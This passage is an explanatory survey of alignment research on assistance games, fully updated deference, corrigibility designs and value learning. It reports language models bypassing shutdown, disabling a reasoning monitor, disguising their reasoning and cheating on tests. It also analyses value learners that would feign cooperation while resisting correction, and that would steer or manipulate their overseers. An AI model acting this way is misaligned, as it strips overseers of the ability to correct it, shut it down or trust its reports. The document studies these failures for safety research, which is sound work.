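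Some existing systems show the behaviour such designs are meant to prevent. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and others in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Those models were not built as assistance-game learners, so the experiments don't test the off-switch theorem.

### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person and an AI assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct change to the grid and lose a point for each incorrect one. People had designed the houses for an earlier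 project, and the researchers kept the test houses separate from those used in training.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. A neural network looks at everything both players have done so far and predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and choose its own action. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, while the best assistant trained with standard reinforcement learning built 7%. Early in training, most of the blocks that assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

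In one attempt to improve the standard method, the assistant earned reward only for blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself. An assistance game removes that motive because the assistant and the person share the same reward.

In the main comparison, the researchers tested AssistanceZero against an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. They used simulated people for some measurements and 16 real participants for others. Each participant built a house once for practice, then four more times in random order: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human player.

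| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant | Participants' rating for helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained to imitate a human helper | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, the assistant had built the walls too high. When the player broke a single block, it inferred the right height and removed the other excess blocks. It treated the correction as evidence about the whole plan, as the theory of assistance games predicts.

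The experiment also suggests that an assistant's performance depends on its model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. One, trained to be approximately noisily rational, predicted real players' actions badly and finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with this model, or with another that assumed near-optimal play, performed worst. The main tests used a model that combined planning with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 sessions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to language-model agents that can ask users what they mean. To make its tests more realistic, it gives the agent a model of the user that differs from the simulated user.

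AssistanceZero shows that an assistant can start without knowing a complicated goal, infer much of it from what a person does, and use her corrections while it works. It doesn't test whether the assistant would let her switch it off, because neither player can stop the other and the assistant gains nothing by resisting when she breaks a block. The goal, a house plan, is also much simpler than human values in the ways that matter most for correction. The person can look at the finished plan, the plan doesn't change, and the assistant's predictions can represent every possible house. If the assistant misjudges the plan, it loses a point for each wrong block, and either player can remove the block on the next move.

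## Why a learner may stop deferring once it has learned enough

AssistanceZero removed its extra blocks because the player knew the plan and it didn't. A learner that is uncertain about its overseer's values has a reason to accept her corrections as long as it can learn more about those values from her. Once it has learned all it can, her corrections give it no new information, and that reason is gone. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a learner that expects to reach this point may start resisting shutdown long before it does.

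Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out part of the difficulty at the end of their paper on the off-switch game, in which the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision about the switch. A robot with another source of information might do better to disable the switch, use that source and decide for itself. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and the human overseer makes the wrong decision one time in ten. Deferring to her is worth 5. If the robot could disable the switch and consult records of her past choices that mislead it only one time in twenty, bypassing her would be worth 5.5.

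### Six policies

In Arbital's example, an AI considers three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, and gives each a probability of 1/3. No single outcome comes close to the best possible under all three. The AI believes that people know which function is right and would achieve a fairly good outcome under it without the AI's help. It starts to favour $U_1$ and acts on it. When it then sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button, it concludes that $U_1$ is wrong and gives the other two a probability of 1/2 each.

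Suppose the best the AI can do under one function is worth 1 if that function is right and 0 if it isn't, and that people would achieve 0.6 without the AI. The table shows the value the AI expects from each policy.

| Policy | Before the programmers move | After it rejects $U_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Optimise $U_1$ | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2. Optimise $U_2$ | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3. Optimise $U_3$ | 0.33 | 0.50 |
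| 4. Optimise the average of the functions it still considers possible | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5. Shut down and leave people to pursue what they want | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6. Avoid shutdown, learn more, then optimise | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the AI had only the first five policies, it would shut down, because people, though worse at optimising, would be pursuing the right goal. A longer list of candidate functions strengthens the case for shutting down. With a hundred equally likely functions, acting at once would be worth only 0.01. The case is weaker if some compromise does well under every remaining function. For example, if $U_2$ counts paperclips and $U_3$ counts staples, filling half the universe with each would probably score higher on average than anything people would do.

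The sixth policy changes the result. The table assumes that the AI has a 0.95 probability of identifying the right function if it keeps running and studying people. Given this, the AI prefers to keep running whenever that probability is higher than the 0.6 that people would achieve. Adding more candidate functions makes acting at once look worse, but it doesn't make shutdown look better relative to learning first unless it also makes the right function harder to identify.

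One objection is that people wouldn't have to manage alone after a shutdown, because they could repair the AI and restart it. If the repaired version would achieve 0.97, shutting down would be the best policy after all. However, the AI has to estimate how much better the repaired version would be, and if it gives no probability to a flaw in the way it learns values, it will conclude that there is nothing to repair.

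### If none of the candidates is right

All the numbers in the table are the AI's own estimates, so they would be the same even if none of the three candidate functions were true. Suppose the best outcome under each candidate is worth 0 under people's real values, $V$. The AI still expects 0.95 from the sixth policy. It avoids shutdown, settles on whichever candidate best predicts what people do, and optimises that candidate. The result is worth 0 under $V$, and people would have achieved 0.6 without the AI.

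Arbital uses $T$ for the utility function the AI would have after taking in all the evidence it could reasonably obtain. If some uncertainty remains that no evidence can resolve, the AI acts on the average of the remaining utility functions. It therefore behaves like an AI whose designers had written $T$ into it from the start. If the best outcome under $T$ is bad under $V$, the AI has the same reasons to resist correction as any other AI with a wrong fixed goal.

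This explains why a value learner may resist changes to the way it learns, as Soares and Fallenstein warned. A new prior that led to something other than $T$ would make the AI learn values that are wrong by its current standard.

Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives a simpler illustration. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley.) An AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but it isn't sure which colour that is. Its programmers try to persuade it to let them switch it off, arguing that they will then make many good things in the right colour. The AI asks them what the colour is, and then carries on with its plan. It treats people as a source of information, but it is uncertain only about the colour.

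An AI that has nothing left to learn about values can still have other reasons to defer. Clark counts an agent's goal as settled only if the agent also expects that people won't help it correct mistakes it makes while pursuing that goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knows a person's utility function exactly could still choose a disastrous action because it lacks a fact the person knows. These reasons are likely to weaken as the AI becomes more capable than the people overseeing it.

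### Why the resistance starts early

The AI in the example doesn't yet know whether it will settle on $U_2$ or $U_3$, but it can already tell that in either case it will do better if it is still running when it finds out. Arbital supports this with the fact that a rational Bayesian agent can't expect its beliefs to move in a predictable direction. If it knew that tomorrow's evidence would make it more confident of something, it should be more confident today. So if people can predict that the AI will eventually want to run things without their interference, a sufficiently intelligent AI can predict this too, and will act on it now.

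An AI in this position might cooperate for a long time, because asking people questions is part of the sixth policy. It would appear to respond to most corrections in the same way as an AI that intended to keep accepting them. The difference would appear when people tried to shut it down or change how it learns.

Arbital explains why a designer can't prevent this by making the AI believe that it can never find out whether $U_2$ or $U_3$ is right. The AI has a reason to shut down only if it thinks people would pursue whichever one is right. In that case, it can learn which one that is by watching them.

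If people instead behaved the same way in both worlds and achieved 0.6 in each, the AI could not learn which world it was in by watching them. But their behaviour would show that a single course of action can be worth 0.6 under both functions. A more capable AI could probably find one worth more, perhaps 0.8, and would prefer that to shutting down. If the AI's uncertainty had no connection with human behaviour, it would have no reason to defer to people in the first place.

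The post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* argues that uncertainty about its utility function keeps a learner cautious only while it expects to learn more. Even a very uncertain learner will act on its average estimate as though it were sure if it doesn't expect any observation to change its mind. The post measures how much the learner expects to learn by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its later beliefs and its present ones, and cites a theorem that this expected gain falls to zero fairly quickly.

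### Whether the fault lies in the prior

Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, argued that none of this counts strongly against building AI systems that are uncertain about human values. In the harmful version of Arbital's example, the AI assigns the true values zero probability. Supporters of the approach would agree that this mistake is fatal, but Vendrov considers it a separate problem. If the true values are among the candidates, the AI resists shutdown because it expects to serve those values better by continuing. If it is also well calibrated, so that what it considers 95% likely happens 95% of the time, then it is probably right, and shutting it down would be a loss by people's own standards.

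The AI could still be wrong because of an error in its code, but Vendrov notes that such errors threaten nearly every approach to alignment. Vendrov takes more seriously the possibility that developers will select AI systems more for acting effectively than for having accurate beliefs. On this view, fully updated deference combines two other problems: a wrong prior and the competitive disadvantage of keeping an AI well calibrated. Vendrov doesn't claim that either is easy to solve. For example, a prior over every possible computer program would include the truth, but an AI might be unable to reason with it in practice.

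Rohin Shah took a similar position in a comment on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*. Shah mainly worried about getting the distribution over utility functions right. If that problem were somehow solved, Shah thought maximising expected utility would be fine, even though the AI would prevent people from shutting it down and so be "aligned but not corrigible". Another reader asked why anyone with such a good prior would put it straight into a superintelligent agent. It might be safer to do the learning first and inspect the result before anything acted on it.

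Paul Christiano replied to Vendrov that nobody knows how to get the prior right. Many researchers expect it to be wrong, or expect the available data to leave human values undetermined. They are interested in corrigibility because it might let people correct an AI without first solving that problem. They take fully updated deference to show that uncertainty about values doesn't make this possible. Vendrov sets the prior aside, so his argument doesn't address their concern. Christiano cited his essay on the easy goal inference problem for the central difficulty, which is that even complete data about human behaviour doesn't show which actions were mistakes.

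Christiano still saw some grounds for optimism. An AI may be far from learning everything it can, and its uncertainty could be useful until then. He also thought a realistic learner would be very unlikely to kill everyone out of ignorance of what people want, since they so obviously want to stay alive. Narrow value learning might also work well enough for an AI to learn a reason to accept correction.

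Christiano also reported a conversation with Russell, who accepted that inferring human goals may be hard even with unlimited data and computing power. Russell hoped that cognitive science could keep pace with AI, so that researchers would always have a good enough model of people for the AI systems of the day, even if never a perfect one. Christiano found this mostly plausible for a short transitional period, or if AI systems did much of the cognitive science themselves.

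### Russell and Yudkowsky

Alexander's post also contains an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. Russell compares learning values to computing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Someone still has to write a correct algorithm, but doing so is real progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But he thinks this is progress only towards an AI that needs no correction, and that if the rule contains an error, the AI will not let people edit it.

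Russell also objects that an AI could become certain of a terrible utility function only if its prior ruled out everything better. He adds that if the AI learned a function 0.1% different from the true one, and people got 99.9% of the possible value, they would be far better off than on their own. Yudkowsky answers that the AI doesn't have to become certain, because it stops learning when gathering more evidence would lose more value than it gains, and then optimises its average estimate. He believes that for any learning rule people now know how to state, this average will be far from human values.

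Russell's third objection applies the off-switch theorem to the sixth policy. If the AI wants to keep running and observing, it would lose nothing by announcing this and letting a rational human decide. In the numerical example, though, every candidate function makes the sixth policy worth more than shutting down. If the human still refuses, the AI can only conclude that she has made a mistake, because none of its hypotheses allows for its plan being bad. The off-switch theorem would apply again if the AI assigned some probability to its own learning going wrong in a way she could recognise.

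Russell and Yudkowsky largely agree about what an AI would do once it had finished learning. Astral Codex Ten identifies their main disagreement as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. If that can't happen, Russell's argument works; otherwise, Yudkowsky's does.

The results on misspecification support Yudkowsky on one point. A learner with a wrong mistake model can become confident of false values even if its prior includes the true ones, as in the example of the employee who put off her report. But the results don't show that the final estimate would be disastrously far from human values, as Yudkowsky believes. His claim covers every rule that anyone can state, and he supports it in the exchange by saying he could find the fatal flaw in any particular one.

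In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions a broader version of the argument. An AI may have many goals, including respect for people's welfare, and a catastrophe would set back many of them. Self-preservation can help with one goal without being the best choice overall, so an AI that cared about people might accept shutdown if its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. This is plausible if the AI recognises that the event would be a catastrophe, but an AI that has settled on the wrong values might consider it a success.

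The shutdown experiments by Schlatter and others don't resolve the dispute, because the language models in them were not value learners. Thorstad reports that the three most capable of the thirteen models avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time while working through a list of maths problems. But a team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped avoiding shutdown once the instructions explained how to allow it. The models may have been confused about which instruction took priority.

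According to Arbital, an uncertain AI would accept shutdown for the right reason only if it believed that its own reasoning about values would end in the wrong answer, even after taking the attempted shutdown into account. An ordinary Bayesian learner never believes this, because it treats the attempt as more evidence, updates, and trusts the result. Arbital compares this to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which Death, who predicts people's choices extremely well, tells a man that whether he stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo, he will have chosen the city where he dies. Some unusual decision theories can represent this kind of reasoning, but Arbital identifies none that yields an AI that accepts correction.

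### Designs that separate deference from learned values

Several recent designs avoid the problem by giving the AI a reason to accept correction that doesn't depend on what it has learned about human values. Benavoli and colleagues, who give shutdown instructions absolute priority, explain why an ordinary utility function can't achieve the same result. If shutdown had a fixed value whatever the overseer said, the AI would try either to bring it about or to prevent it. The value of shutdown must therefore depend on whether the overseer has asked for it. Thorstad's dog behaves similarly. He would rather eat the disgusting thing he has found on a walk, but he drops it when told to.

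Even then, no finite penalty for evading an order is enough, because a valuable enough task would outweigh it. The AI therefore considers the task only when choosing between equally obedient options. *The Law of Stop* (2026) attributes to Conitzer a proposal in which the AI's main goal is to be switched off.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies the idea of strict priorities to a wider set of rules. The AI has five separate utility functions:

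- $U_1$ is +1 if the AI proposes an action and waits for permission, and −1 if it acts without permission or shuts itself down.
- $U_2$ falls if the AI changes the chance that its off switch will work.
- $U_3$ is +1 if everything the AI tells the overseer is true, and −1 otherwise.
- $U_4$ falls, to −1 at worst, as the AI's action alters how well it could pursue a range of other goals. This discourages irreversible steps.
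- $U_5$ measures success at the task and lies between $-B$ and $B$.

The AI maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ in decreasing order. One of the conditions on the weights is

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

Suppose $B$ is 10 and the weights are 73 for deference, 50 for keeping the switch working, 42 for truthfulness, 41 for reversibility and 1 for the task. The AI loses 146 points if it acts without permission. It could gain at most 84 points for truthfulness, 41 for reversibility and 20 for the task, a total of 145, so waiting is always better, however sure the AI is that it knows what the overseer wants. Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game with private information, the best policy always waits for permission, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps. Unlike the guarantees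 for assistance games, this one still holds if the overseer makes mistakes.

An AI that always waits for approval can still do harm, since the overseer may approve a bad action. Nayebi's proof that people benefit on average assumes that the overseer switches the AI off whenever she should expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average. *The Law of Stop* notes that Benavoli's design similarly works only if the surrounding infrastructure can cope when the AI stops.

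In practice, an AI would have to learn to measure deference, truthfulness and the other qualities it is meant to have, and it would make errors. For a single round, Nayebi shows that the probability of breaking a rule is at most proportional to the size of those errors. The theorem for longer tasks is much weaker. It applies only if the AI values utility one step ahead less than a ninth as much as utility now, and its upper bound on the probability of failure grows more than ninefold with each extra step. The theorem therefore offers little assurance about an AI that makes long-term plans.

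Nayebi's AI also asks permission for every action, so it can do only as much as the overseer has time to approve. Thorstad argues more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by making AI systems less capable. This is a serious drawback for ambitious value learning, whose purpose is to do better than people can.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) tries to avoid that drawback with a method that turns almost any goal into one that accepts updates, including shutdown, when people send them through designated channels. In Hudson's example, a robot crossing a grid to reach a target has to pass over a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. If the designers punish the robot for refusing requests, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it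 tries to trigger extra ones. Carey's repairs had similar problems.

Hudson first gives the robot the ability to refuse any update at no cost, so that it has no reason to make the detour. The robot then gets a reward for each action as soon as it chooses it. The reward equals the total the robot could expect under its original goal if it took that action and refused all updates. It gets this amount even if it accepts them, plus a small bonus, $\delta$, for accepting. Finally, it considers only the reward for its current choice and ignores later ones. If $a$ is the action and $Q(s, a_{\text{refuse}})$ is the expected total in situation $s$ with updates refused, the new reward is

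$$R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a_{\text{refuse}}) + \delta \ \text{ if it accepts updates}, \qquad Q(s, a_{\text{refuse}}) \ \text{ if it refuses}$$

The table shows how this works with invented values and a bonus of 0.5.

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target, accept shutdown | 6 | 10.5 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
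| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.5 |

The robot goes straight to the target under both goals, but it refuses to shut down under the original goal and accepts under the transformed one. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that doesn't place value on which goal the AI has. Until someone requests an update, the AI performs as well as it would have under the original goal, provided that the results of its actions don't depend on which goal it is pursuing. The AI would accept correction even if the original goal were a badly mistaken estimate of human values.

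The proof assumes that the AI cares only about the reward for its current choice. Hudson considers this a reasonable default for a neural network trained in this way, but acknowledges that nobody can be certain what training produces. The proof also requires that preventing an update reduces this reward at least slightly, because otherwise the AI has no reason to avoid doing so. An AI that accepts every correction may still do serious damage before anyone sends one, or block an update as an unintended side effect of something else it does.

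Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had to write code that could pass the tests only by cheating. A second model monitored their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the instructions gave the models the ordinary goal of passing the tests and told them they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%, though they still cheated in about 92% of cases.

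## When the values being learned can change

So far, we have assumed that the overseer's values stay fixed while the learner's estimate of them changes. But a learner that acts while it learns can change both the evidence it learns from and the overseer. In either case, it may end up with an accurate estimate of values that it helped to choose.

### Steering the answer

A value learner needs some values before it has finished learning, or it would have no reason to do anything. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that these early values affect what the learner does, and therefore what people tell it. He calls it motivated value selection when an agent manipulates how it acquires its later values so that they suit its present ones. The agent could do this without lying, by putting each question to whoever was likely to give the convenient answer,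 or by waiting until that person was tired.

His example comes from a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks it equally likely that its goal should be to bake cakes or to cause deaths, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake is worth 1 if cake is the right goal, and each death is worth 1 if death is. The agent can also ask its programmers first, and their answer will settle which goal is right.

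Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its current values, which are evenly divided. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

This design mistake has a simple fix. The agent should value each outcome by the goal that would be correct if that outcome occurred, as in Bostrom's version of Dewey's rule. A cake baked after the answer "cake" then counts as 1, and three deaths after the answer "death" count as 3. Asking has an expected value of 2, so the agent asks.

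The repair fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmers will say "cake". Asking is now worth 1, because the agent would then bake one cake. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent's values change only when it hears the answer. It therefore avoids the question and causes three deaths. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have given up some utility to ask.

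Armstrong's remedy is to require of values what already holds for a rational agent's beliefs, that the agent can't expect them to move in a predictable direction. If $P(C_u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the correct utility function, then for every action $a$ and every fact $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C_u \mid h, a)\big] = P(C_u \mid h)$$

An agent that meets this condition and knows it would hear "cake" already values cake, so it gains nothing by not asking. The condition has to hold for every fact because some messages mix facts with values. Suppose the agent will learn which option is easier before it acts, and a reliable source is about to tell it that the harder option is the right one. Hearing this would leave cake and death equally likely to be right but lower the agent's expected utility from 1.5 to 1. If the condition didn't cover facts, the agent would avoid the source.

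Armstrong didn't know how to build such an agent in general. He offered a simpler one that gets compensation whenever its values change, which Carey later tested with off switches. This agent neither resists nor encourages the change. However, it has no reason to protect the machinery that updates its values, and it would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now.

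### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned the problem into a test for any method of learning a reward function. A learning process is riggable if the learner's choice of actions can change which reward function it expects, on average, to end up with. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on background facts about the world, so that everything the learner does and sees matters only as evidence about those facts. If $R$ is a reward function, $h$ the learner's history of actions and observations, and $\mu$ a possible world, an uninfluenceable process has the form

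$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

The main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the first answer as its goal. Banking is easier, with a reward of 10 for success, compared with 1 for succeeding as a doctor. In the experiment, the child is a program on a small grid, with money on one side, a stethoscope on the other, and the father nearer than the mother. Each step costs 0.1, and a child that asks nobody gives each goal equal weight.

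The experimenters treated the mother's answer as the truth and compared this child with a second program that pursues whatever the mother would say, whether or not it has asked her.

| What the child knows | What it does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Second program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then back to the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
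| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing: all four pairs of answers are equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, but not on which career | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

A child who knows its parents disagree can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. A child who knows both will say "doctor" can keep banking possible by never asking. Both processes are riggable because the child can make one career more probable. If all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the child can't do this, so the process isn't riggable. But it is still influenceable, because the choice of parent determines the career whenever the parents disagree. It becomes uninfluenceable only when the parents are certain to agree, because asking either one then reveals the same fact.

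Riggable learning can also make the learner lose reward under every reward function it might adopt. If asking the mother took away a point under both reward functions, a child that knew she would say "banker" would still ask her, because it would get 9 as a banker, against 1 as a doctor if it asked the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process will produce losses of this kind under some relabelling of its reward functions.

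The learner in the bus example avoids this problem. It treats the overseer's values as a fact that her choices reveal, so it can't expect any action to push its estimate in a particular direction. If it asks her about the park on a wet morning, it should allow for the rain's effect on her answer. But if its designers had defined her values as whatever she answers, it could get a particular answer by choosing the weather in which to ask. A learner can therefore rig the result if its design defines values as the outcome of a process it can affect, but not if the design treats behaviour as evidence of values that are already settled.

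Armstrong and colleagues show how to turn any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. Suppose an AI has to maximise whatever reward someone will write on a note an hour from now. It can write the note itself. If it instead has to maximise the reward someone would have written had nobody switched the AI on, writing its own note achieves nothing, because that note is no evidence of what the person would have written.

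This protection makes correction harder. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers must define a great deal rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". If they define the target badly and the overseer later objects, her objection counts only as evidence about the target they defined, so she cannot repair the target itself. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to modify.

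### Changing the overseer

Uninfluenceable learning needs a fact for the learner to discover. Assistance games assume that the human's values never change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops this assumption. Two of its five authors, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, had helped develop assistance games.

In their model, a person has a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can alter it. Each state comes with its own reward function $R_\theta$. The total reward for a series of actions is

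$$\sum_t R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ the AI's action at step $t$. The formula is incomplete until someone decides which $\theta$ should judge each step.

In one of their examples, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer who rates each further exposure at +100. If each exposure is scored by Bob's values at the time, the AI loses 100 on the first and gains 100 on every later one. Over any period longer than two steps, its best policy is to convert him and keep showing him conspiracy theories, even if it knows exactly what he wants at every moment.

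Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of completing the formula.

| Objective | Who judges the AI's actions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | Rewards the AI for making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores every objection she had along the way |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Locks in her first values, and may still push her away from them |
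| Natural shifts | The person she would have been at each step without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on her natural development, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI must leave the course of her values unchanged | May leave the AI with almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with the AI looking only one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
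| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and the AI may still move her away from it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every person she could become, none of whom may be worse off than if the AI did nothing | Often permits only inaction |

Judging everything by a person's initial values doesn't always remove the motive to change her. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. His AI can motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but by his initial values the AI should keep him a poet indefinitely.

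Some current systems resemble the riskier options. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time is close to the real-time objective. Training a chatbot on people's judgements of its finished answers is close to the final objective, which may help to explain why chatbots flatter their users. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that an AI can satisfy people's expressed preferences either by respecting their agency or by shaping what they want, and that measuring satisfaction doesn't reveal which it did.

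More data about the person would not settle which judge is right. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows every reward function and how each one changes, and the choice is still open. They also note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome, such as one in which Bob hates his first piano lessons and comes to love playing. As with the choice between planners and rewards, somebody has to supply an assumption to settle the question.

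This rules out any version of ambitious value learning that scores the AI by the values people end up with. Other versions remain possible, because a utility function can depend on whole histories and could give a low score to those in which the AI talked Bob into his new beliefs. But the learner would then also need to learn which changes Bob considers legitimate. That depends on his metapreferences, which may themselves be bad. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no explicit way to represent such preferences.

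Carroll and colleagues use tiny examples, which prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. They are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could make acceptable trade-offs, since people manage to help friends whose values change even though they have no theory of how to do it.

### Whether there is one target

Even if a learner avoids influencing people, it could have no definite values to learn. In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objected that a person with different memories would have different values. Shah accepted that starting from the person as she is now only reduces the difficulty. A person may still settle on different life goals depending on which of two convincing moral arguments she hears.

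Dai also proposed learning a person's values only from the kind of life she would choose while working out her values. He agreed with Shah that this assumes she makes that choice without mistake, and that the assumption was false in his own case. He wanted to be free from manipulation only because he didn't know how to let an AI argue with him about his values safely. If he had known how, he might well have let it. Shah thought the method might still come close enough to produce a great future.

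Shah's other reply is that a ranking of all possible sequences of actions yields a utility function. That is enough if values are fixed, but if they can change, the utility function depends on who does the ranking and when. Bob would rank the sequences without conspiracy theories at the top before his conversion and at the bottom afterwards, and both rankings yield valid utility functions.

How serious this problem is depends on how much the values a person might end up with differ. Another participant hoped that, without outside pressure, the order in which he met new arguments would rarely decide whether something very important to him stayed important. If so, a learner can aim for what his possible conclusions have in common. But if those conclusions differ widely, ambitious value learning fails, because no amount of evidence about the person would lead to one answer. Participants expressed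 both hopes and doubts about how much a person's conclusions would differ, but they offered no data.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is the best-known attempt to define a target despite this uncertainty. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In the sense that matters, Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky extends this to what people would want if they also thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.

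The further the extrapolation goes, the less certain it becomes. Yudkowsky names three measures of the difficulty. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much a person's wishes contradict each other, as when she would reject a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. An AI following the proposal would act only on wishes that many people's extrapolations strongly share. It would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Where humanity's future depends on decisions people have not yet made, it would leave the options open and wait.

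This partly answers Dai's objection, because the AI doesn't need a complete utility function for everyone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of people who all want to avoid destruction by a paperclip-making AI but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the destruction and not interfere with the choice of toppings. According to the article, if people's extrapolated values didn't agree even about the destruction, that would be a reason to suspect the extrapolation method.

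The proposal also limits the AI's power to change the values it is meant to learn. It defines those values as what people who exist now would want under conditions that never come about, much like what someone would have written in the envelope if the AI had stayed off. Arbital rejects the simpler idea of predicting what civilisation will think in a thousand years, because the AI would affect the answer. Predicting what people would think without the AI is no safer, since they might have damaged their own minds by then.

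Under Carroll and colleagues' classification, coherent extrapolated volition is a privileged reward, so someone has to justify the choice of extrapolation. The extrapolation may also fail to protect people like Derek. Yudkowsky wants it to take account of acts that a person will predictably regret. But if Derek fully understood that he would hate being a poet and still wanted to become one, the conflict between his present and future selves would remain.

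As a safeguard, Yudkowsky says a young AI should stop guessing and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down if spread and muddle are too great. But a learner with a wrong model of human mistakes can reach a false answer that is confident and consistent, which would not trigger the safeguard.

The designers also can't keep adjusting the definition until its results look right. Arbital warns that, after a dozen attempts, the version that passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden. One such flaw was in a method for weighing people's wishes against each other, based on Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament of ethical theories. In this method, bargaining starts from a lottery that could make anyone dictator. Suppose 1% of people truly wanted to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be a hundred times as bad as heaven would be good. They could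 demand the whole future in return for not creating it. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with this observation and accepts it as reason enough to reject the lottery.

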